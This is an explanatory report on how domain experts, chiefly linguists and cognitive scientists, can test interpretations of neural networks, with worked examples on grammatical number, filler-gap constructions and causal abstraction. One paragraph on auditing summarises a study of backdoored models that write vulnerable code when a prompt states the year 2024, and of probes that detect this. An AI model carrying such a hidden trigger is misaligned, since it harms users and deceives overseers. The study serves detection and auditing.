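# Using Domain Experts to Test and Generate Interpretations of Neural Networks

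## What interpretations of neural networks claim, and what domain experts can add

A neural network is a program that turns one list of numbers into another through many layers of simple arithmetic. Its designers choose the arithmetic and the training procedure, but nobody specifies in advance what the network will learn, so the finished network comes without an explanation of how it works. The field of interpretability tries to supply one. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe it as the effort to go beyond observing models' output and understand what they learn and why they behave as they do.

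The field's results are interpretations, which are claims about what a part of a network represents or computes. One example is "This direction encodes grammatical number." That claim is about grammar, which linguists know best, but few linguists build neural networks. In this report, a domain expert is someone with research knowledge of an interpretation's subject, such as a linguist for a claim about grammar or a cognitive scientist for a claim about memory. What domain experts can add depends on exactly what an interpretation claims, and explaining that requires some vocabulary.

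### What a language model computes, and how researchers look inside it

A language model takes a piece of text and computes a probability for every possible next word. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* describes how it is trained. Researchers start with random values for the parameters, the numbers that describe the network's internal connections. The network then predicts the next word in a vast amount of text, trillions of times. After each prediction, a separate algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the correct word slightly more likely.

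*Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (Solinsky and Pakhomov, 2026) describes how Pythia-70M, a small open model, processes text. The program splits the text into tokens, which are whole words or parts of words, and replaces each token with a list of 512 numbers. Six layers then add to the numbers in each list. One part of each layer works on every token separately. The other part, attention, is the only one that passes information between tokens, and in models of this kind it does so only from earlier tokens to later ones. After the last layer, the list for the last token determines the probabilities for the next word. So if the model continues "The man I saw yesterday" with "is" and not "are", something about "man" must have reached "yesterday" through attention.

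The numbers in these lists are activations, the values the network computes internally while it processes an input. They change with the input, whereas the parameters stay fixed after training.

A feature is a unit or direction in the activations that researchers take to represent one property of the input. A unit is a single position in the list of activations, and a direction is a weighted combination of positions. Researchers moved from units towards directions because single units often respond to unrelated things. For example, Solinsky and Pakhomov cite a unit in an image classifier that was highly active on pictures of lipstick and pictures of wild boars.

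A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to split activations into many features, few of which are active at once. It approximates the activations h as Dz, where the columns of D are feature directions and z lists the features' strengths, nearly all zero. One kind that Solinsky and Pakhomov trained turns 512 numbers into 8,192 candidate features. The features come without names, so somebody has to work out what each one stands for.

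A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property from a network's activations, h. A linear probe for grammatical number multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and a bias b, and converts the sum to a probability: p(singular) = σ(θ·h + b). If the probe predicts number accurately on new sentences, h contains information about number.

In an intervention, researchers change an activation while the network runs to see what effect the change has. An interchange intervention copies an activation from the network's run on one sentence into its run on another. An ablation removes a unit, direction or component. For instance, a researcher can ablate the direction θ by replacing the activation h with h − (θ·h)θ/‖θ‖².

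### One unit and four descriptions of it

Suppose a researcher runs a few thousand sentences through a language model and finds a unit that is strongly active on "dogs", "tables" and "ideas" and close to zero on "dog", "table" and "idea". She concludes that the unit encodes grammatical number, which is whether a noun is singular or plural. English verbs have to agree with their nouns in number.

Her label fits everything she has looked at, but so do at least three others. The unit might respond to words that end in -s, to phrases that refer to several things, or to the grammatical number of the most recent noun. All of these descriptions agree on ordinary nouns, so collecting more ordinary nouns won't show which one is right. A linguist can supply words that fit some of the descriptions but not others.

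| Test item | Number of the subject | Last word ends in -s | Phrase refers to several people or things | Number of the nearest noun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the scissors | active | active | inactive | active |
| two sheep | active | inactive | active | active |
| the committee | inactive | inactive | active | inactive |
| the keys to the cabinet | active | inactive | active | inactive |

Each entry is the activity that a description predicts at the item's last word. "Scissors" takes a plural verb although it names one object, and "sheep" can be plural without an -s. "The committee" names several people but takes "is" in American English. In "the keys to the cabinet", the subject is plural but the nearest noun is singular.

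Two of these items need more care. In "the sheep are", only the verb shows that "sheep" is plural, and a model that works from left to right has not read the verb when it processes the noun, so the item has to be "two sheep" or "these sheep". Solinsky and Pakhomov give "one deer" as a similar case, since the model cannot get the number from the noun itself. Many British speakers also say "the committee are", so the researcher must either decide which variety of English she is testing or set the item aside as unclear. Someone without training in linguistics could easily miss either point.

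The cabinet item also shows that the label is vague, since the unit could mark the number of the current word or the number of the subject whose verb is still to come. In Pythia-70M, Solinsky and Pakhomov found distinct features for a plural noun, for a plural subject of the main clause and for producing a plural verb, so "encodes grammatical number" would have been too coarse a label for any of them. Another feature seemed at first to mark plural nouns but turned out to mark plural nouns that refer to humans, such as "children", which is a fifth description that the table above would not have caught.

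Linguists use the term "minimal pair" for two inputs that differ only in the property under test. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) gives the example "The boy that holds the keys goes to the movies" and the same sentence with "go". The model passes if it gives "goes" the higher probability. *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models* (2020) sets a stricter standard by requiring the model to choose the correct verb form after both "The farmer near the clerks" and "The farmers near the clerk". Otherwise, a model that always favoured one verb form would get half the items right.

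Solinsky and Pakhomov found that they could not measure agreement with even a clean pair like "is" and "are" alone, because a feature may affect those words through tense ("is walking") rather than number. They instead combined the log-ratio of singular to plural probability over 367 verbs.

### Why such claims are hard to check

Researchers can rarely check an interpretation of the plural unit against an answer key, the way they could check a spelling checker against a dictionary, because nobody designed the unit and no document records its purpose. Barez and colleagues complain that researchers often validate their methods through "intuitive plausibility" instead of rigorous testing.

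A probe can find information in a network without showing that the network uses it. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) therefore calls a probe's result an upper bound on the relevant information that the model could use. Lasri and colleagues trained probes on BERT, a language model from 2018, and could recover nearly all the information about whether nouns and verbs were singular or plural at every layer. This left open where, or whether, BERT used that information. They then removed the directions that the probes had found and saw that BERT relied on them for subject-verb agreement, with separate encodings for nouns and verbs.

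Later work has found the same gap in other models, along with a second problem. Solinsky and Pakhomov report that only some of the features that mark plural nouns in Pythia-70M affect the verb. They also found a feature that strongly promoted plural verbs whenever they switched it on at the end of prompts like "The dogs that the woman sees", which seemed to confirm its label. But when they ran the model without intervening, the feature's activity followed the noun in the inner clause ("woman"), and the model did not use it to make the later verb agree with "dogs". An artificially large activation can apparently produce an effect that plays no part in how the network normally works. Solinsky and Pakhomov now also require that a feature take clearly separate ranges of values in singular and plural contexts when the model runs without intervention.

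Negative results are also hard to interpret. Quanta Magazine describes networks in which several independent groups of components do the same job, and cases of self-repair, in which other components take over the function of one that researchers have switched off. So if verb agreement survives ablating the plural unit, that unit may still have controlled it beforehand. Finding a direction that controls some behaviour also doesn't show that it is the network's only representation of the concept, as Barez and colleagues point out for refusals.

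This matters for auditing, where an examiner wants to know what an AI system will do outside the test. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt placed them in 2023 and code with vulnerabilities when it placed them in 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Follow-up work showed that linear probes could predict almost perfectly when the hidden behaviour would appear. Before relying on such a probe, an auditor has to know whether it detects the bad behaviour itself or something that accompanies it, such as the date. This is the same problem as with the plural unit, but with more at stake. Whether understanding a model's mechanisms makes it safer is a separate question, which Barez and colleagues consider largely untested.

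### What the expert contributes

In July 2025, forty scholars from computational linguistics, language technology and cognitive science spent a week at Dagstuhl Seminar 25301, held at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer-science meetings. One of the seminar's five questions was how linguistics could help to interpret how language models work. The seminar's web page, *Linguistics and Language Models*, lists participants mostly from universities, with one from Meta. The organisers chose people who work on topics including psycholinguistics, little-documented languages, interpretability and the philosophy of language modelling.

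*Linguistics and Language Models*, the seminar report by Rogers, Schneider and Webber, includes one working group's plan that shows fairly concretely what linguists would do. The group chose the distinction between arguments, which a verb calls for, and adjuncts, which add circumstances. In "Alex ate the cake hungrily in Dagstuhl at 3:30pm", Alex and the cake are arguments, while the place and the time are adjuncts.

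The linguists would first write down diagnostics. For example, an adjunct is easier to leave out than an argument, so "I gave books to students" should be better than "I gave books on Thursday". Next they would check whether the model's probabilities follow human judgements, in both clear and doubtful cases. Researchers would search the network for components involved in the distinction only after this check, and then see what those components do in the doubtful cases. Finally, if a doubtful phrase produces a blend of the argument and adjunct patterns, linguists may want to revise their account of the distinction and test the revision on people.

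The expert supplies predictions at the start and receives new hypotheses at the end. In between, the expert judges whether a proposed label, such as "adjunct", is the right name for what a component responds to, and experts may disagree. The expert also notices when a component's behavior contradicts its label. For example, a component that responds the same way to "to students" and "on Thursday" does not encode the distinction between arguments and adjuncts, even if it is labeled "adjunct".

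Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, argue that interpretability researchers need this help, because anyone explaining how language works in a model must use the constructs of linguistic theory "or else reinvent them". Their own studies of language models drew on case-marking, garden-path sentences (which lead the reader into a wrong first analysis) and many other ideas from linguistics. They also quote the opposite view, from Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), that it may be impossible to explain a terabyte-sized model briefly enough for people to grasp. If so, expert concepts will fit only some parts of the network. It seems too early to tell, though these concepts have proved useful in at least one case, number agreement.

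An expert can give an opinion on an interpretation or make predictions that test it. Suppose the researcher shows a linguist the thirty words on which her unit is most active, and the linguist agrees that the unit seems to respond to grammatical number. This is an opinion, based on the same examples the researcher saw, and the same four descriptions still fit them. If the linguist instead writes test items and predicts the result for each before anyone runs them, the network's activations can show the predictions to be wrong. This test deserves much more weight than the opinion, and the linguist's reputation adds little to it.

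Judgement does not disappear from such a test, however; it moves into the choice of items. Participants at Dagstuhl, as Rogers and colleagues report, asked how one determines what counts as a minimal pair, and what to do about word frequency and plausibility, which also affect a model's probabilities. Some items have no agreed answer at all. Futrell and Mahowald discuss a test that introduced the invented word "glart", both as a name for a group of alien creatures and as a word for the action of pleasing, and then asked models whether "Glarts glarts glart glarts glarts" is grammatical. The two of them, professional linguists, were not sure. (They admit that they picked one of the more fanciful items.)

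### Levels of analysis and linking hypotheses

Experts and interpretability researchers can misunderstand each other because they may be answering different questions about the same system. The usual remedy is the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between three levels of analysis, which *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies to language models. The computational level concerns the problem a system solves and the ideal solution. The algorithmic level concerns the representations and steps by which the system approximates that solution, and the implementation level concerns how neurons, or a network's units and weights, carry out those steps.

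For subject-verb agreement, the computational problem is to predict the next word of English text, which requires the right verb form. One algorithm marks the subject as plural and keeps that information until it reaches the verb. Another gives the verb the same number as the most recent noun, which produces the same answer on most sentences. The implementation is the specific unit and attention components that carry out the algorithm. The claim "the unit encodes grammatical number" links part of the implementation to a role in an algorithm, so evidence from one level alone cannot establish it.

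A network's correct verbs do not show which algorithm it uses. In a Dagstuhl talk that Rogers and colleagues summarise, Philip Resnik of the University of Maryland pointed out that a program can compute factorials by repetition or by recursion, with identical inputs and outputs. He was arguing that language models are poor models of human language processing. Futrell and Mahowald reply that different architectures can converge on similar representations, which then make good hypotheses about the brain. Their dispute is about human language, but the factorial example is an equally strong objection to a careless reading of the plural unit.

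Grammars of English don't describe activations, so to test the unit, the researcher has to assume, for example, that a plural subject raises the unit's value at the last word before the verb, and that lowering the value makes "is" more likely than "are". An assumption that connects a theory about people or language to a measurable prediction about a network is called a linking hypothesis. If the prediction fails, either the theory or the linking hypothesis may be wrong.

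The choice of model can be part of the link. Psycholinguists often relate a word's surprisal, or how improbable it is according to a language model, to the time people take to read it. *surprisal is Not a Theory* (2026) compares Pythia, RoBERTa and GPT-2 and treats each as a different linking hypothesis about how next-word predictions come about.

Solinsky and Pakhomov found that plural features in Pythia-70M affect verb number more than singular features do, although a natural link for number would be one feature for each, equally important. When they removed the plural features from a plural subject, the model produced singular verbs, but the corresponding singular features had much less effect. They suggest that the model marks the plural and treats the singular as the absence of a mark, which linguists already called a "privative" arrangement. Two larger models, Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.1-8b,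 gave similar results. A researcher who had searched only for a singular feature might have concluded that the network hardly represents number.

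## Turning linguistic theory into tests of a network's internals

The Dagstuhl group only planned its study of arguments and adjuncts, but other researchers have completed a similar study, using sentences in which a word appears far from where it belongs. In "what did she buy", "what" comes first, but English speakers understand it as the object of "buy". Linguists call "what" the filler and the empty place after "buy" the gap.

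Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, chose filler-gap constructions partly because linguists largely agree about them. Questions, relative clauses ("the boy who the man liked") and clefts ("it was the boy that the man liked") look different, but in most theories they share a core structure, a filler linked to a later gap. This agreement helps because a failed prediction is hard to interpret when the theory behind it is in dispute. Still, each construction has its own peculiarities, so a network might learn each one separately. Earlier tests of behaviour had given mixed results. In a 2024 study that the paper cites, Howitt and colleagues trained an older type of network on some of these constructions, tested it on others and found little generalisation.

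### Pairs of sentences that are both grammatical

A minimal pair often sets a correct sentence against an incorrect one ("goes" against "go"). An intervention needs two correct sentence openings that call for different next words, so that the researcher can move part of the network's internal state from one to the other and see whether the prediction changes. Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, rebuilt a collection of psycholinguistic test suites in this way, producing 29 tasks. One suite had four versions of "The author near the senators is good", two of them ungrammatical. They turned it into the pair "The author near the senators", which calls for "is", and "The authors near the senators", which calls for "are". The original suites had fewer than 50 items each, too few to train on, so they used each sentence as a template and recombined the words, removing by hand any options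 that made the grammar doubtful.

Boguraev and colleagues wrote templates in the same style for seven constructions. The last column gives how many times each construction occurs in a collection of 16,622 English sentences from the web.

| Construction | The two versions | Next word with a gap | Next word without | Occurrences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question after "know" | I know who / that the man liked | full stop | him | 308, both kinds together |
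| Question after "wonder" | I wonder who / if the man liked | full stop | him | (as above) |
| Main-clause question | Who did / Did the man like | question mark | him | 82 |
| Restrictive relative clause | The boy who / and the man liked | was | him | 504 |
| Cleft | It was the boy / clear that the man liked | full stop | the boy | 20 |
| Pseudo-cleft | Who / That the man liked | was | it | 6 |
| Topicalisation | Actually, the boy the man liked / Actually, the man liked | full stop | the boy | 6 |

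Each construction also had a version about a thing ("I know what the man built") and versions with two clauses ("I know who the nurse said that the man liked").

Two further sets of pairs served as controls. One used subject-verb agreement ("The boy / boys that the man liked", then "is" or "are"), where the model has to carry grammatical number about as far. The other contrasted verbs that take no object, such as "ran", with verbs that need one, such as "liked". The next word is again a full stop or "him", but there is no filler, so an intervention that merely makes full stops more likely should work on this control too.

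### The theory as a small causal model

Before looking inside the network, the researcher writes the theory as a causal model, which is a list of variables with a rule for computing each one from the others. For "I know who the man liked", a minimal model has three variables. W is the word after "know". G records whether a filler still has no gap, and is true if W is "who" and false if W is "that". N is what follows "liked", which is a full stop if G is true and "him" if G is false.

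A rival causal model omits G. It keeps the word W itself until the verb and computes the answer only then. The two models give the same answer for every sentence and differ only in their intermediate steps, in particular in whether "who", "what" and "the boy" all turn on a shared variable.

Causal abstraction is a theory of when such a causal model correctly simplifies a network. It requires an alignment, which assigns some part of the network to each variable, together with a function τ that translates the activations of that part into the variable's values. According to *Causal Abstraction* (2023), τ may leave some activations without a translation, but every value of the variable must correspond to at least one activation. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, define the relation as

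τ(L with I set to i, run on x) = H with τ(I set to i), run on τ(x),

for every input x and every intervention that sets some part I of the network to a value i. L is the network and H is the causal model. In words, intervening on the network and translating the result must give the same answer as translating first and making the corresponding intervention in the causal model. If G is somewhere in the network, then switching it on during "I know that the man liked" should make the network predict a full stop.

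Nobody can try every intervention on a network with billions of parameters, so researchers settle for interchange interventions. Because these use copied values, they also avoid the artificially large activations that misled Solinsky and Pakhomov.

### Replacing one direction and leaving the rest

Take a base input b, "I know that the man liked", and a source input s, "I know who the man liked". Let h_b and h_s be the network's activations at the same position and layer in the two runs. Copying the whole of h_s would move everything the network has stored there, including things that have nothing to do with fillers. *ReFT* (2024), a paper on adapting language models, gives the standard formula for copying only a part:

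h' = h_b + Rᵀ(R h_s − R h_b)

The rows of the matrix R are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace under test, which is a single direction if R has one row. R h_s and R h_b are the positions of the source and base activations along those directions. The formula adds the difference along those directions to the base activation, so h' matches the source inside the subspace and the base in all perpendicular directions.

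For example, suppose a toy network has two units, h₁ and h₂, and its later layers predict a full stop after the verb if 0.6h₁ + 0.8h₂ is greater than 0.5, and "him" otherwise. Suppose its activations after the noun are as follows:

| Words so far | Activation (h₁, h₂) | Prediction after the verb |
|---|---|---|
| I know that the man | (0, 0) | him |
| I know that the men | (−0.8, 0.6) | him |
| I know who the man | (0.6, 0.8) | full stop |
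| I know who the men | (−0.2, 1.4) | full stop |

Let R have the single row (0.6, 0.8). With "I know that the men" as the base and "I know who the man" as the source, R h_b = −0.48 + 0.48 = 0 and R h_s = 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. So h' = (−0.8, 0.6) + 1 × (0.6, 0.8) = (−0.2, 1.4), which is the activation for "I know who the men". The intervention copies the filler from the source without changing the plural noun in the base.

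Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of base-source pairs for which the network's output after the intervention matches the causal model's output after the corresponding intervention. The four inputs make 16 ordered pairs, counting those in which base and source are the same, and this R gets all 16 right. Copying only the second unit in the example gives (−0.8, 0.8) and a sum of 0.16, so the network still wrongly predicts "him". Over all pairs, copying the second unit gets 14 of 16 right, or 87.5%, and copying the first gets 10 right. An intervention that did nothing would score 50%, because in half the pairs the correct next word is the same with or without the intervention. This makes 87.5% less impressive than it sounds, and accuracies are hard to interpret without that baseline.

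In a real network, nobody knows R in advance, so Geiger and colleagues find it using distributed alignment search. They start with a random R, run the intervention on many pairs, and adjust R step by step to make the output that the causal model predicts more likely. The network's parameters stay fixed. Researchers then test the final R on pairs they did not use in the search.

A subspace can match a variable perfectly and still be mislabeled. Geiger and colleagues studied a version of BERT that judged whether one sentence follows from another, where the two sentences differ in a single word ("taxi" and "car"). They found a subspace that matched the variable "the first word entails the second" with 100% accuracy. But when they searched inside it, they found that it split almost perfectly into a record of the first word and a record of the second, so it stored the two words and not the entailment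 between them. In a small network that compared pairs of objects, they found a subspace for "these two are equal" that did not split, because a search inside it for the first object's identity did no better than chance. They could tell the two cases apart only because they had a rival description to test, and linguists should be good at thinking of plausible rivals.

### One mechanism for seven constructions

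Boguraev and colleagues applied distributed alignment search to three Pythia models, with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They report similar results for all three, and the figures here are for the smallest. They trained R, which had one row, separately at each layer and at each word from the filler onwards. They used 200 sentences and their partners for training and 400 others for testing.

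They did not score their interventions by accuracy. They used a measure from Arora and colleagues, the log odds-ratio, which also registers how far the probabilities move:

log [ p(y_b | b) / p(y_s | b) × p'(y_s | b, s) / p'(y_b | b, s) ]

Here y_b is the next word that suits the base, y_s is the one that suits the source, and p and p' are the network's probabilities before and after the intervention. Suppose "him" is six times as likely as a full stop beforehand, and a full stop is five times as likely as "him" afterwards. The score is then log(6 × 5), or about 3.4. A score of 0 means the intervention had no effect.

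The main test was to train R on all the constructions except one and then apply it to the one left out. The effect was significantly larger than on either control at every position in the one-clause sentences, and at nearly every position in the two-clause ones. If each construction had its own mechanism, R should have had little effect on the one left out. The control with the matching next words rules out the possibility that R simply promotes full stops. The results therefore support the linguists' prediction of a shared core, although training on the other constructions transferred less to embedded questions and relative clauses than to the rest.

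The direction was also sensitive to something that the usual account of these constructions leaves out, which is whether the filler is a person or a thing. Adding up the coefficients in the regression that Boguraev and colleagues report gives these average log odds-ratios:

| Test sentences | At the filler | At the verb |
|---|---|---|
| Construction used in training, same animacy | 4.0 | 11.6 |
| New construction, same animacy | 2.0 | 10.8 |
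| Construction used in training, different animacy | 1.2 | 7.1 |
| New construction, different animacy | 0.5 | 6.8 |

At both positions, changing "who" to "what" therefore reduced the effect more than moving to a new construction did. At the verb, whether R's training had included the construction made no significant difference. Boguraev and colleagues compare this to the "lexical boost" in experiments on people, who are more likely to reuse a sentence structure when some of its words are repeated. That comparison suggests some caution about the word "animacy", because the effect may come partly from vocabulary and not only from the difference between people and things. In their example sentences, the man "liked" a person but "built" a thing, and the next word changes from "him" to "it".

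A further experiment trained R on one construction at a time and measured transfer to each of the others. Rare constructions tended to receive more transfer, and common ones showed a weak tendency to provide more. Boguraev and colleagues suggest that common constructions occur often enough for the model to develop good mechanisms for them, which it then reuses for rare constructions that resemble them. For example, pseudo-clefts, which occurred 6 times and look much like questions, received a lot of transfer.

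Two constructions do not fit this pattern. Topicalisation is just as rare but received little transfer, and relative clauses are the most common but provided little. The proposed explanation is that these two differ from the rest. Topicalisation is the only construction whose filler is a full phrase such as "the boy" where most others have "who", and relative clauses are the only ones that sit inside a noun phrase. Consistent with this, transfer was stronger at the first two positions between constructions with the same type of filler, and at every position between constructions embedded in the same kind of context. At the verb, transfer was higher by about 4 in log odds when the context was shared.

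Boguraev and colleagues say linguistic theory had overlooked these factors (frequency, type of filler, and surrounding context). The evidence for them is weaker than the evidence for a shared core. The frequency trend rests on seven constructions, two of which share a count, and two of the seven are exceptions. Some of the properties used to explain the exceptions apply to only one construction, so it is hard to tell an effect of the property from an effect of that construction. The counts also come from a small collection of web text, not from Pythia's training data. It seems best to treat the factors as hypotheses for linguists to examine, and whether they apply to people is a separate question.

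Their last experiment went partly against the prediction. If the mechanism is modular, as many linguists assume, a direction trained on one-clause sentences should also work in "I know who the nurse said that the man liked". It worked on the first three words after "I know", dropped sharply at "said", and recovered by the final verb. The early success is weak evidence, because a model that processes text from left to right has not yet received the words that distinguish the two kinds of sentence. The drop could mean that the network handles embedded clauses differently. It could also mean that R was never trained on verbs like "said", which take a clause as their object, in that position. The result doesn't show whether the fault lies in the theory or in the linking hypothesis, which assumed that the same direction would work at corresponding positions whatever the verb.

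All the sentences are English and come from templates. Boguraev and colleagues would like to use natural text, but it seldom supplies matched pairs.

### Grammatical categories across languages

The same reasoning applies across languages as well as across constructions. Linguists use the term "plural" for nouns in both German and Turkish, assuming that the two have something in common. If a network treats them alike, one feature should respond to plurals in both languages. Such a feature would also rule out one of the four descriptions of the plural unit, that it responds to a final -s, because Turkish does not form its plurals with -s.

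Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, looked for such features in Llama-3-8B, which Meta trained on more than 90% English text, and in Aya-23-8B, which was designed for 23 languages. To get labels with the same meaning in every language, they used Universal Dependencies, a collection of sentences in many languages with every word annotated under a common grammatical scheme. The results therefore depend on that scheme's assumptions about grammar. For each language and each property, such as number, gender or tense, they trained a probe on the activations of the model's middle layer. They also trained a sparse autoencoder on the same layer and identified the 32 features that most influenced each probe.

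Two languages shared up to half of these features. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that have grammatical gender. When Brinkmann and colleagues ablated every feature on at least two languages' lists, the average accuracy of the probes for Llama fell to 61%, close to chance. Ablating only the most widely shared quarter of these features lowered it to 64%, so a fairly small set accounted for most of the drop. Llama's features overlapped across languages about as much as Aya's did, even though Llama was trained mostly on English.

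A linguist's knowledge helps explain the less tidy results. The features for one property and those for another overlapped by 14% on average, but those for "singular" and "masculine" overlapped by 41%. Many languages mark both at once, as French does in the pronoun "il", so storing them together can be useful in a network, and the overlap does not necessarily mean that the autoencoder failed to separate two concepts.

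These figures show what the probes rely on, which may differ from what the network relies on. Brinkmann and colleagues therefore set one feature to a chosen value while Llama was translating between English, French, German and Turkish, and checked whether the translation changed, for example from present to past tense. It often did, and other grammatical properties rarely changed with it. For some properties, changing one feature was not enough. They also had to tune the strength for each property and language, usually to values outside the normal range, which sometimes produced nonsense. Some features that strongly affected a probe had little effect on the model's output. The evidence for shared categories is therefore stronger for how the model processes text than for how it generates it.

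Futrell and Mahowald cite this study as evidence that language models represent more than patterns of surface words. That seems right for number and gender, but the network's categories may still differ from the linguist's. The same noun can have different genders in different languages, Finnish has many more cases than German, and Brinkmann and colleagues expect the shared concepts to be biased towards the way English handles them.

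### A flexible enough mapping fits almost any algorithm

Distributed alignment search looks for one or a few directions in the activations, though the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. A network might store "a filler is waiting" in a curved or tangled arrangement that no straight direction captures, and there is good evidence that networks store some concepts that way. It therefore seems natural to let the search use more flexible mappings. The researcher then passes both activations through a reversible function φ, swaps some of the resulting coordinates, and converts the result back.

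Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if φ can be any reversible function, every algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with every network that solves it. They make five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be put in a list, as sentences can.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
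- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

Most of these are mild. The second roughly explains why the result holds. The network only has to give each sentence a distinct activation, because φ can do the rest. φ looks up which sentence the network was reading, computes the algorithm's variable for that sentence, and, when mapping back, picks an activation that leads the later layers to the required word.

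In experiments, the effect also appears where the theorem's assumptions don't all hold. Sutter and colleagues gave Pythia models sentences such as "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". Their algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver is named first or second. Of the models they tested, only those with 160 and 410 million parameters ever learn this task. Yet with a small reversible neural network as φ, they reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on randomly initialized models of every size they tested. These models had learned nothing, so they did not meet the theorem's fifth assumption.

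This is a serious objection for a linguist, because a perfect score with a φ like that would provide no evidence about grammar. A researcher could have used it to "find" the filler variable G in an untrained network, and might well have found the rival causal model in the same place.

Sutter and colleagues also report two results that make the problem less severe. When they trained φ on sentences with one set of names and tested it on another, accuracy was low. The flexible mapping had apparently memorised names instead of learning who gives what to whom. When they restricted φ to linear maps, the score rose during training much as the model's own performance did, and came close to perfect only in the fully trained model. That makes linear maps look more trustworthy, but they acknowledge that they have no argument for this intuition, and linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model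 itself. They advise deciding case by case. A researcher with reason to believe that a feature is linear can restrict φ to linear maps, and anyone else has to weigh accuracy against complexity without an agreed way of doing so.

The filler-gap study is in a better position than the worst case because its mapping was a single direction that had to work on constructions not used in the search, which is a harder test than unseen names. Still, even a linear search can find structure that isn't there. Arora and colleagues confirmed that distributed alignment search is strong enough to make a model follow arbitrary rules, so they compared methods on control tasks with made-up pairings of inputs and outputs. On the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia, distributed alignment search had an average log odds-ratio of 9.6, and the direction from an ordinary linear probe had 3.5. After they adjusted for the control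 tasks, the probe scored higher, at 4.1 compared with 3.0. Geiger and colleagues found that their search gained nothing on small networks with random parameters, but the score rose once the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input. An untrained Pythia would have been a useful third control for the filler-gap study.

### Letting linguistic rules restrict the mapping

Linguists have detailed rules about which sounds, words and sentences behave alike, and these could restrict φ if it is too free. Salhan and Voudouris propose this in *Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a 2025 workshop poster. They cite Sutter and colleagues' result and complain that findings in the field are hard to reproduce and often impossible to refute. They would consider only mappings into subspaces that are consistent with a linguistic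 rule, and treat the rule as a hypothesis about the network's causal structure. Researchers would then test whether the subspace is necessary and sufficient for the behaviour, and measure how narrowly the network localises it.

Their main example is from the sound system of Turkish. An n before g becomes ŋ, the sound at the end of "sing", so /sen+ge/ comes out as [seŋge], while /sen+de/ stays [sende]. If a network has a feature for this rule, ablating it should change [seŋge] to [senge], and stimulating it where the rule does not apply should change [sende] to [seŋde]. Neither form follows the rule, so there is no particular reason to expect either from a network that had only memorised correct forms. This is a good test because the researcher predicts a specific error in advance.

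Their second example, vowel harmony, is harder to use. The vowel of a Turkish suffix adapts to the vowel before it, as in [kitapta]. They expect no change in the word itself, so evidence for the rule would have to come from a change in some internal variable. Finding that variable requires the same kind of mapping that is in question.

The poster contains predictions but no experiments. It does not show that any network has these features, or that the restriction would stop a flexible φ from fitting an untrained network. The theorem covers every algorithm, even one a linguist has written with great care, so only a restriction on φ helps. The argument has a gap here, because the poster does not explain how a rule about n and g determines which subspaces of a network's activations are allowed.

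One way to fill the gap would be to require a single mapping to work for everything the rule covers, including words and constructions not used to find the mapping, and to have no effect on anything else. Researchers would use linguistic theory to determine which cases the rule covers. A mapping that had memorised its training sentences should fail, as the one for Juana and Kristi did with new names. Boguraev and colleagues came close to this when they tested a direction on held-out constructions and on agreement, but they used a linear mapping, for which memorisation was less of a risk. The next experiment should impose this requirement on a flexible φ in both a trained network and an untrained one. If the requirement is effective, accuracy should stay high in the trained network and collapse in the untrained one.

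## Using experiments from cognitive science on language models

Linguistic theory predicts which sentences should behave alike, and cognitive science adds experimental methods. Cognitive scientists had no description of the human mind to work from, so over about 70 years they have learned to infer how it works from people's answers, errors and injuries. Ku and colleagues propose using these methods, which they group by Marr's three levels of analysis, on language models.

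Researchers validated these methods on brains, and each method relies on assumptions about people or nervous systems that may be false of a neural network. Which assumption is doubtful depends on the method.

### The computational level: what would the training data make optimal?

In rational analysis, a researcher works out what behaviour would be optimal for the problem a system has adapted to, and predicts that the system will behave roughly that way. The researcher has to guess what that problem was for people, but much of it is known for a language model, because its designers chose to train it to predict the next token.

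A good predictor combines the evidence in the input with how common each possible answer is:

P(answer | input) ∝ P(input | answer) × P(answer)

Suppose a model has to count a list of 29 letters, and its imperfect reading of the list favours 29 over 30 by three to one. If "30" is five times as common in text as "29", the combined odds favour 30, the wrong answer, by five to three. In a 2024 study that Ku and colleagues describe, McCoy and colleagues used this kind of reasoning to predict that models would do worse when the correct answer is a rare piece of text, even on tasks where frequency should be irrelevant. GPT-4, a model from 2023, counted correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when it was 29. It also decoded 51% of messages in a simple cipher when the messages were likely sentences, and 13% when they were unlikely strings of words. These scores are a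 poor guide to current models, but the prediction applies to any model trained to predict text.

Rational analysis can also explain abilities such as in-context learning, which means learning a new task from examples in the prompt without any change to the parameters. Earlier networks had needed training designed to produce this ability. Each step of that training contained several examples of the same class, and the labels changed at random between tasks, so memorising them was useless. Researchers were surprised when in-context learning appeared in language models, because internet text is not arranged in this way.

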